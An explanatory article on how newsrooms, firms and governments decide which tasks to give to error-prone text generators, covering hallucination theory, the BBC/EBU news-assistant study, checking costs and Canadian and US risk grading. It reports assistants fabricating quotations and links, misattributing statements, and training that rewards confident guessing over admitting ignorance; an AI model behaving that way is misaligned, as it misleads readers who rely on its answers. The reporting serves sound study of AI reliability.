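# How organizations decide which tasks to delegate to unreliable text generators

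## Text generators, their errors and the tasks handed to them

A text generator is a large language model that people use to produce, rewrite, summarise, translate or extract text. Familiar products include ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Newsrooms, law firms, hospitals, consultancies and public bodies use them, and because the output is fluent but sometimes false, each has had to decide which tasks to delegate. Delegation means giving a step of the work to a text generator while a person or an organization stays responsible for the result, as when a solicitor signs a letter that a model drafted.

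How far to delegate a task depends a good deal on the error rate, the share of outputs on that task that contain a material error before anyone checks them. The rate is defined for each task because the same system can have very different error rates on tasks that look alike.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large statistical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Developers fit the function in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it until its probabilities match an enormous body of existing text. In post-training, they adjust it further to favour answers that people or automated graders score highly. Many products also search the web and add the retrieved pages to the text the model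 continues.

Pretraining does not check sentences against the world, and a sentence with the wrong date is as good English as the same sentence with the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

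Their explanation starts from an easier problem, that of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Half the statements in the test come from error-free training text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate badly:

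err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model outputs an error, err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and the paper argues that it is small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is a fraction of one per cent. A name gives no clue to the date, so for a birthday missing from the training text the sorter does little better than chance, and the bound approaches 100%. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. The same analysis gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Quotations, case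 numbers and dosages are arguably closer to birthdays than to spelling.

Post-training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, so tuning for the score favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth minus 0.8. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human graders also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training then rewards the confidence. Polish is at least weak evidence that a human author took care, but a text generator produces it just as easily when the facts are wrong.

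There is disagreement about how pessimistic to be about these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents both the statistical account and a stronger, mathematical one, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination (the usual name for confident falsehood) across all inputs. But that proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors by their definition. The 2026 paper also reviews evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. So the theorems establish that some errors will occur somewhere, but not whether the rate on a particular task is one in three or one in ten thousand, which is what an organization needs to know.

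### Kinds of error

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), provides real examples. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news.

Fabrication is output that states something with no source as fact. When asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity supplied a quotation from a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else. Several assistants also produced plausible links to web pages that had never existed.

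A misattribution attaches the wrong name to real words or facts. For example, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", but it was the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, who said this, as was clear from the cited source.

A summary distorts its source when it changes the source's meaning. For example, ChatGPT summarized the case of Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent 38 years in prison. It wrote that the police reopened the case after he was exonerated. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The evaluator thought the error was unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint.

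An omission can mislead even when every word is true. ChatGPT reported that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. The source recorded 219 events but had enough data to investigate only 29, and climate change had worsened 25 of those. Omitting the 29 made it appear that climate change had intensified about one in nine of the events studied, rather than nearly all of them.

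Some assistants also gave outdated facts. In late May 2025, three of them named Francis as the current pope, weeks after his death. Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

One answer can contain several of these errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as a factual source, linked it to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information, and altered the wording of a quotation from the sketch. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU uses much narrower categories of error, including invented links, false claims about whether a source is available, and over-confident tone.

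### The steps of a piece of writing

Organizations usually decide step by step which parts of a writing job to give to a text generator and which to leave to a person. For an article on a city council's budget, the first step is finding the material, which includes the budget itself, last year's version, the auditor's letter and the people who object. The next steps are extracting the figure for libraries from page 143, summarising two hundred pages in one, and perhaps translating a statement from a residents' group. The remaining steps are drafting the article, editing it for length and style, checking it against the documents, and deciding whether to publish it.

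In extraction, summary and translation, the source text determines what is correct. If a budget gives libraries £4.1 million, any other figure for that allocation is an error. The same is true of editing a finished draft, as long as the instruction is to change the wording and leave the facts alone. Having the source leaves less room for invention, but it does not prevent errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers across ten trials were 2 and 3, even though the word was in the question.

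Finding material and drafting from a bare instruction are more open tasks. The system has to supply content from the web or from its training, and an error may leave no trace in the copy. If the system misses an auditor's letter, a reporter who doesn't know the letter exists won't notice the omission. A text generator can also check a draft against its sources, but the check is then subject to the generator's own mistakes. Checking by hand is slow, and journalists in the BBC and EBU study reported that working through one answer could take several hours. An organization can also automate the decision to publish, which produces no text, but it will still have to answer for the result.

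### What the BBC and EBU measured

The study is among the largest of its kind, and people cite its headline figure far more often than its design. The broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. Each put the same 30 core questions, drawn from real audience searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The recommended prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without seeing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy (including that of direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing, and context. A "significant" accuracy problem was one that could materially mislead a reader.

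The BBC and EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some problem in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%. These answers made claims that the cited page did not support, gave no sources, or made unverifiable claims about sources. Accuracy followed at 20% and missing context at 14%. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, counting the core questions and some extra local ones. This is about what one would expect of systems whose training rewards guessing.

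Gemini raised the overall figure to 45%; without it, the figure is roughly a third. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, and gave 483 of the 848 answers with a serious sourcing fault. The test itself may have caused some of Gemini's problems. Its answers often used phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster with no link or a link to another source, and the BBC and EBU suspect that the opening request for the broadcaster's own sources prompted this. Results also ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, on about 120 answers each, and some of that spread probably reflects how strict the graders were. On the other hand, nobody chose the questions to trip the assistants up, and the long preparation kept out most breaking news, on which they are known to be weak.

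The products have also changed. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, both several generations old by late 2026, and the share of problem answers in the BBC's results had fallen from 51% to 37% in the six months before. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the October 2025 numbers in July 2026, in its coverage of an EBU event in Geneva. The BBC and EBU wrote that their method relied so heavily on human reviewers that it would have to change before it could be run regularly.

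The kind of task matters more to anyone deciding what to delegate. To answer "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", an assistant has to find pages, choose among them, extract facts, condense them, attribute them and write the result up, and a failure at any step counts against the answer. Summarising a document that the user has supplied involves no search and hardly any attribution, so much of the largest category of fault could not arise. The study's closest figure for that task is that 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy. Even in those cases the assistant had picked the article, and sometimes only claimed to have used one. The 45% figure is therefore not an error rate for AI summaries, and the study did not test transcription or translation.

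### One system, several error rates

The same data show that it makes little sense to call one of these systems reliable without naming the task. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant fault, calculated from the published counts. The row for quotations covers only answers that contained quotations.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
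| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Direct quotations | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini did best on general accuracy, though its lead over Perplexity is small enough to be chance. It did worst on sources and quotations. Copilot was the most dependable at quoting and the least dependable on context, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to short answers that left no room for background. A buyer who ranked the four on any single measure would choose badly for another. Error rates also varied with the subject of the question. Excluding sourcing faults, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?".

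The same text generator can perform very differently across tasks, mostly because tasks differ in how far the input determines the output and in what counts as an error. In the Birmingham answer, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", when her actual words were "savage pay cuts". The substitution would be acceptable in a paraphrase but is an error inside quotation marks, and a model built to produce likely wording may output a near synonym as readily as the exact words. In transcription the recording determines almost every word, so one would expect a system to be better at transcribing than at quoting from a handful of web pages, and it could well be dependable at transcription but poor at quotation.

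Newer tests had similar results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results did worse. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many of the answers were accurate and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions. The models did less well on figures and policies that had changed, and on rules that differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, which several models presented as if one version applied everywhere.

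A small change in how someone sets a task can affect the result. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organization, tested models on questions about government services and found that each model's answers varied widely in quality. When the researchers gave the models example answers to follow, a common way of trying to improve output, the replies became shorter and less accurate. To know its error rate, an organization has to measure it more than once, with its own documents and instructions.

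## What makes a text easy to check, and when checking pays

Whether a task is worth delegating depends on its verifiability as well as the text generator's error rate. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a competent person can tell whether an output is right. A generator that gets one date in ten wrong can still be worth using if an editor can check every date against a source document. A generator that misses an important study in one search out of fifty may not be, because nobody can discover the omission without searching again.

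*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, lists verifiability, criticality and reversibility among eleven task characteristics that affect how to delegate. It mostly concerns AI agents that hand work to other agents, but the characteristics apply equally to an editor using a chatbot. Code that comes with tests is highly verifiable, while open-ended research is not. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the work goes wrong, and reversibility is how far they can be undone. The paper classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible. The text may be the same in both cases, so the time to check it is before it is sent.

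### Four levels of verifiability

Tasks fall into four rough levels, depending on whether a checker can compare the output with a source in hand, must look up an outside record, must redo the work and compare the results, or has no agreed standard to judge it by.

Translation, transcription, summary and extraction can all be checked against a source, but some checks take much more work than others. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. A reviewer can check a fee extracted from a fund's offering document by finding one line, but has to redo the sum to check whether a closing balance follows from an opening balance and a log of 15 to 24 transactions. The models were also less accurate at reconciling balances, averaging 80%, whereas they extracted every field correctly. One weak model lowered that average, and the other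 three scored between 92% and 99%. The test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the models would probably score lower on real documents.

A summary is harder to check than a transcript. A reader can check what it says against the source, but whether it includes enough is partly a matter of opinion. *For the record*, a review of software that turns spoken consultations into clinical notes, describes transcription as a matter of fidelity to what people said, whereas deciding what a record can safely leave out takes judgement. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 facts that software had flagged as possibly missing from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

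A citation points to an outside record, such as a law report or a company register. It usually takes minutes to find out whether the cited item exists, but longer to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it, because somebody has to read it. An organization can speed this up by requiring the text generator to quote the passage it relies on, so that a simple search shows whether the words are there. Ahuja applied that test to filings from public registers and found that 92% to 93% of the cited passages occurred in the filing. A genuine passage may still fail to support the claim, and the search can also miss genuine passages. A fifth of the apparent failures came from converting the filings to another format.

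Some outputs can't be checked without redoing the work. If a text generator lists eight studies on a question, a reader can look up all eight and still not know whether it missed a ninth. A reporter who never hears about an auditor's letter has the same problem. Searching a second database gives some reassurance, but each extra search adds work and proves the list complete only if it covers everything.

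News judgement and tone have no agreed standard. Two experienced editors may disagree about which story should lead the page without either making an error that a check could find. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a separate attribute, subjectivity, and would keep a person involved to specify what is wanted. Subjectivity comes in degrees. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in each occupation to compare unlabelled versions of the same assignment, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An expert's approval of such work is evidence of its quality, but weaker than a match between a figure and its source.

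One article can involve all four levels, and how an editor divides the job affects how much of it is easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until each piece has an outcome that someone can verify precisely. For the council budget, an editor would ask for the library allocation and its page number before asking for any prose about library cuts. But splitting adds work, and the pieces can all be correct and still leave out the most important fact.

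### Why omissions are harder to find

A reader can ask where a false statement came from, but to notice an omission, they have to know or work out what should have been there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that to certify that a list of acceptable answers is missing nothing, a reviewer has to produce the complete list, which was the author's job. When they planted defects in such lists, AI reviewers caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Part of that gap came from reviewers that objected readily to anything. After subtracting the rate at which reviewers objected to sound lists, the detection rates were about 30 percentage points for added items and 9 for missing ones, and the figure for missing items was within the range of chance.

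Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same pattern in clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and had AI judges score both. Counting ties as half, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Telling the judges to look for omissions barely helped. Listing the facts in the transcript and asking whether the note contained each one worked better. This method replaces an open question about completeness with a series of comparisons against the transcript, but it still missed most of the omissions.

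The evidence about people is more limited and suggests a different pattern. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though neither very often. This may be because doctors have a fair idea of what such a message should contain. The logical difficulty with omissions applies to anyone who lacks that idea, but so far the large gap has been measured only in software.

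### Who can check, and who does

How easy a text is to check depends partly on who is checking it. An editor who reads no Spanish can't check a Spanish translation, even with the English original in hand. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge 20 machine translations of COVID-19 guidance. Bilingual annotators had rated half of them safe to share and half in need of review. The participants were better at recognizing the good translations than the bad ones, although missing a bad translation is the more harmful mistake.

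Seeing a machine translation of the Spanish back into English improved their decisions. So did a table of questions about the text, which showed answers from the original beside answers from the back-translation. The table helped more than an AI-written assessment of the translation did. Coloured highlights over suspected errors made no significant difference. Because a back-translation is machine output and can hide or introduce errors, these aids seem most useful for deciding which texts to send to a bilingual editor. Ki and colleagues selected examples on which the bilingual annotators largely agreed, and ordinary translations will include more doubtful cases.

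A competent checker who has the source may still not look at it. Lawyers have filed invented citations that a database search would have exposed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, separated the ability to check from the decision to check. An AI model reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs, each containing nine figures that it could look up in the companies' filings. Thirty per cent of the briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the errors that got through were on lines it never looked up. The experiment shows how much a decision to check can depend on a belief about the error rate, though it covered only one model, with a price list for checks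 and errors in its instructions, and did not measure how people behave.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an organization has one generated text and must decide whether to check it before use. Let e be the error rate and d the detection rate, the share of errors the check finds. Let L be the loss from an error that goes out, r the cost of repairing an error the check finds, and c the cost of the check. For simplicity, assume that a text contains at most one material error and that the check raises no false alarms.

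Without a check, the expected loss is e × L. With a check, the organization pays c every time. It pays r as well if there is an error and the check finds it, and L if there is an error and the check misses it. The expected cost is then

c + e × d × r + e × (1 − d) × L

Subtracting this from e × L leaves e × d × (L − r) − c, which is the net saving. Checking therefore pays when

e × d × (L − r) > c

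A check is valuable only when a text is wrong and the check catches the error, because the organization can then repair the text instead of bearing the loss. This happens in a fraction e × d of texts, where e is the fraction of texts that are wrong and d is the fraction of those that the check catches.

Suppose a check takes £20 of an editor's time and finds 80% of errors, and each error found costs £50 to repair. If a published error costs £1,000, checking pays when the error rate is above 20 / (0.8 × 950), which is about 2.6%, or one text in 38. If a published error costs £50,000, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, or one text in 2,000. At an error rate of 1%, the check loses an average of £12 per text when a published error costs £1,000 and saves £380 when it costs £50,000.

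The threshold also depends on the detection rate. If the editor finds only 30% of errors, the threshold in the £1,000 case rises from 2.6% to 7%. For a text with a 5% error rate, this check would then miss too many errors to be worth £20, but that doesn't make the text safe to publish.

The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming published a factory version of this reasoning in 1986. His tipping point is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). If the share of defective parts is above it, the factory should inspect every part, and if below, none. This is the rule above with a perfect check and free repairs. But Deming also assumed that the factory would test the finished product and that any defective part would make it fail (SPC for Excel, *Inspecting Supplier Material*), so the loss was the cost of repairing a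 product that was still in the factory. A text usually has no such final test, so an error that the editor misses reaches a reader, a court or a patient.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for a worker who can hand tasks to an AI system, and examines what happens when the worker and the employer put different values on the loss. In the example above, an employer who stands to lose £50,000 wants a check at any error rate above 0.05%. An employee who has to do the checking, and would lose only the equivalent of £1,000 through embarrassment or a missed bonus, has reason to check only above 2.6%. At error rates in between, the employee can rationally skip the check and leave the employer worse off, without being lazy or trusting the system too much.

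The rule compares one check with no check, but an organization often has several checks to choose from. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI agents that pass work along a chain, extends the rule to this case: a more thorough check is worth choosing only if its extra cost is less than the loss that the extra detection avoids. Suppose a £5 skim finds 40% of errors and the full £20 check finds 80%. With £1,000 at stake, the skim pays above an error rate of 1.3%, but the full check beats the skim only above 3.9%. At 3%, the full check would be better than no check, but the skim would save more.

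An organization can also use a quick check to decide which texts need a more thorough one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), the best policy accepts outputs that score above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest for a stronger check. Ahuja calculated how much review this kind of sorting would save if reviewers relied on a model's stated confidence. They would have had to review all of the output when the tool stated no confidence, but only 49% when it had to cite sources and state its confidence. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries of real filings, however, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

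### When doing the work by hand is cheaper

A check can pay for itself on a text that the organization should never have delegated. If writing by hand costs h, and the writer's own error rate is e_h, then delegation with a check is cheaper only when

c + e × d × r + e × (1 − d) × L < h + e_h × L

Suppose a person can write the text for £100 with a 1% error rate, while the text generator's rate is 10% and its running costs are negligible. With the same check as before, the expected costs per text are:

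| | An error costs £1,000 | An error costs £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without a check | £100 | £5,000 |
| Delegate with a check | £44 | £1,024 |
| Write by hand, no check | £110 | £600 |

In the right-hand column, the check saves almost £4,000, but delegation still costs more than writing by hand. The check misses a fifth of the errors, so 2% of the delegated texts go out wrong, twice the rate for texts written by hand. If the check found 95% of errors at the same price, delegation would cost about £275, much less than writing by hand. At high stakes, the comparison depends far more on how many errors remain after checking than on the writing time saved.

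Delegation can also take longer than working by hand when checking is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect for assignments that took an expert 404 minutes on average to complete and 109 minutes to review when a model had done them. They assumed that the expert would redo the whole job whenever the model's version was not better than a human expert's. The expected time was therefore the model's running time, plus 109 minutes, plus 404 minutes multiplied by the chance of a redo. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beat the human version 12.5% of the time, so using it was slower than working by hand, at 0.87 times the speed. GPT-5, from 2025, beat it 39% of the time, and using it was 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. On running time alone, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert. By the same formula, a model has to beat the human version about 27% of the time for delegation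 to take no longer than working by hand.

The assumption of a full redo is harsh. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but subpar, and an expert could presumably have fixed much of it. Lijo therefore lets the repair take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, which gives a range of 1.12 to 3.56 times the speed of working by hand. The top of the range depends almost entirely on how long the review takes. If a person spent 109 minutes reviewing every output, even an instant, flawless model could not make the process more than 3.7 times as fast. Newer models presumably win more often, but they cannot exceed that limit unless reviewing gets faster.

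Ahuja similarly argues that a tool is worth using, even if a person reviews everything, when checking takes much less effort than producing, as with extracting fields from a document. It isn't worth using for work that depends heavily on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Tomašev and colleagues add that high-consequence work can require such close monitoring that a human is cheaper. For a short, simple task, the overhead of specifying and verifying it can exceed what the task is worth.

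Experiments can make the comparison directly, without separate estimates of e and d. Lijo reanalysed a study that gave consultants a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. The tool therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is 11.5 divided by 0.245.

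### What the arithmetic omits

The rule requires a monetary value for L, and some losses don't have one. An organization can put a large figure on a false accusation or a patient's death, but then the answer depends on the figure it picked. Raising L from £50,000 to £5 million moves the threshold from one error in 2,000 texts to one in 200,000, and few organizations could measure a rate that low. An expected loss also combines everyone's gains and losses, so a publisher's saved time can offset harm to a stranger. Patwardhan and colleagues left catastrophic mistakes out of their time and cost calculations, although experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries would have been catastrophic in real use. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a task is both critical and irreversible, a failure should stop the work or send it to a human, whatever the average cost.

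The detection rate is an average, and a checker whose errors are correlated with the text generator's will be worst at catching the mistakes the generator makes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models an automated checker that errs in 2% of ordinary cases but, at worst, in every case where it shares a fault with the systems it is checking. If such faults affect one case in ten, the checker's overall error rate can reach about 12%, and a trial on ordinary cases would not reveal the increase. In Ahuja's study, one answer key put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key, and all the automated checks passed. Ahuja found the error only after noticing that a result was implausible.

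Errors can also be correlated across texts. If a text generator misreads a benefit rule and an agency uses it to draft a thousand letters, that mistake causes a thousand losses. Checking the first few letters is therefore worth far more than the formula for a single letter implies.

Most organizations also don't know e. They can estimate it by auditing a random sample of outputs, but confirming a low rate takes a large sample. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for being 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold. The number of audited texts should be about three divided by the threshold, and all of them must be free of errors. That is about 114 texts for the 2.6% threshold and about 6,000 for the 0.05% threshold, which would cost £120,000 at £20 a check. The auditors would also have to be better than the editor in the example, since a check that misses a fifth of errors will make the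 system look more reliable than it is. An organization that wants to stop checking because its system has improved has to do this audit first, for each kind of task.

Without an audit, an organization has to guess how reliable the system is, and guessing too high can waste more time than guessing too low. In Lijo's model, the reviewer decides how long to keep looking, and finding an existing error takes five minutes on average. If the true error rate is well above the threshold, a reviewer who believes the system is ten times more reliable than it is wastes about 34 minutes of the organization's time per text, including the time others later spend on the extra errors, compared with about 7 minutes for a reviewer who believes it is ten times less reliable.

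## How medicine and government grade tasks by the harm an error can do

The rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile requires an estimate of the loss from an uncaught error, which hospitals and public bodies seldom have. They instead grade tasks by their stakes, meaning the harm an uncaught error could do, and require more testing, review or approval for higher grades. The stakes depend on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, and who bears it.

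### Four components that come apart

Suppose a text generator drafts a clinic note and lists methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week, as a daily medicine. Only one word is wrong and only one patient is affected, but taking methotrexate daily can kill. Now suppose a benefits agency sends a million letters with an error that causes it to underpay each recipient by £2. The total loss is £2 million, but the agency can correct it with a second payment. Most people would probably consider the error in the note worse, because the harm falls on one person and can't be undone. An organization that only added up the money might rank the letters as worse.

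Whether an error can be reversed often depends on how soon somebody notices it. If an agency sent letters that gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, it could easily correct them before the real deadline. After that, some recipients might have lost the right to appeal.

The fourth component matters because the organization that saves the drafting time often doesn't suffer the harm. A consultancy that puts a wrong figure in its internal slides embarrasses itself, but a wrong medical note can harm a patient who did not choose the software and may never see the draft. Like an employee with little to lose, an organization whose errors fall on outsiders has too little reason to check, which is a reason for someone else to set the grades.

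### How Canada assigns a level

Canada's federal government has graded automated decisions since 2019, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person gets a benefit or a permit. It applies to text generators, among other systems, when they contribute to such a decision.

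The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire that a department must complete. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 52 of these are for the likely impact on people and 55 for the data the system uses. The other 62 are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and a way for people to contest a decision.

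If the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, just short of 80%, the system stays at Level III. One more point would lower the risk score to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II.

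That single point has large consequences, as the table shows. The score bands are as of May 2026, and the other columns summarise requirements in the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Typical effect of the decision | Outside review of the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | The system |
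| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | At least two experts | A person |

Under the 2023 text, a Level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The outside experts review a system's design before the system goes into use. They do not check individual outputs, so their review does not replace having someone read a particular letter or case summary.

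The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The changes strengthened transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The wording proposed in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirements in the table but made human involvement more specific. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance. Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. Under the May 2026 guidance, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

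### What the score leaves out

A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no other points, would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%. That would place it in Level II, where it could decide alone. A real system with such grave effects would almost certainly score more points elsewhere, for example by using sensitive personal data. Still, severity alone cannot put a system in the upper half of the scale, and a department can offset part of the score with good procedures.

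Uncertainty also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A more cautious scheme would do the opposite, since a department that can't tell whether an error is reversible has no grounds for assuming that it is. But departments must complete the assessment twice, at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, so they can replace early guesses.

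The published description of the impact questions includes reversibility and duration but not the number of people affected. High volumes are instead a reason to review the assessment more often. The million underpayment letters could therefore receive a low level and be sent without anyone looking at any of them first. That may be acceptable for a £2 error if somebody audits a sample early.

Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, has assessed tools of this sort, including a prototype assistant that would advise staff working through a backlog of pay cases. The assistant, described in the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, had a raw score of 54 in 2024, which the 15% deduction reduced to 46, and the department put it at Level II. A wrong answer could leave an employee short of money, but the department can usually repay it, and pay staff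 handle the payment rather than the assistant.

### The American rule has two grades

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the rules for federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, and his memo replaced one from the Biden administration. The memo sorts uses of AI into two grades, compared with Canada's four. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, government services, or health and safety.

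Some uses count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they are not. In health care, these include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance, according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

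A high-impact use stays in that grade even with a human reviewer. This is sensible, since otherwise an agency could avoid the safeguards by having somebody click "approve". The European Union's disclosure rule for AI-written text, by contrast, exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

The Canadian and American rules differ most over text that informs a decision without making it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, covers any system that gives an officer information during a decision, including one that summarises a client's file. Under Vought's definition, the same summary counts only if it is a principal basis for the decision. That depends on how the officer works, which an agency's description of the tool may not show. The summary probably isn't a principal basis if she reads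 the whole file and uses the summary to find her way around it, but it is if a heavy caseload leaves her time to read only the summary.

The United States and Canada also treat pilots differently. A small American pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it and people can opt out where possible. In Canada, the rules apply to a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. A wrong decision does the same harm to a person in a pilot as it would outside one, though a small pilot limits how many people can be harmed.

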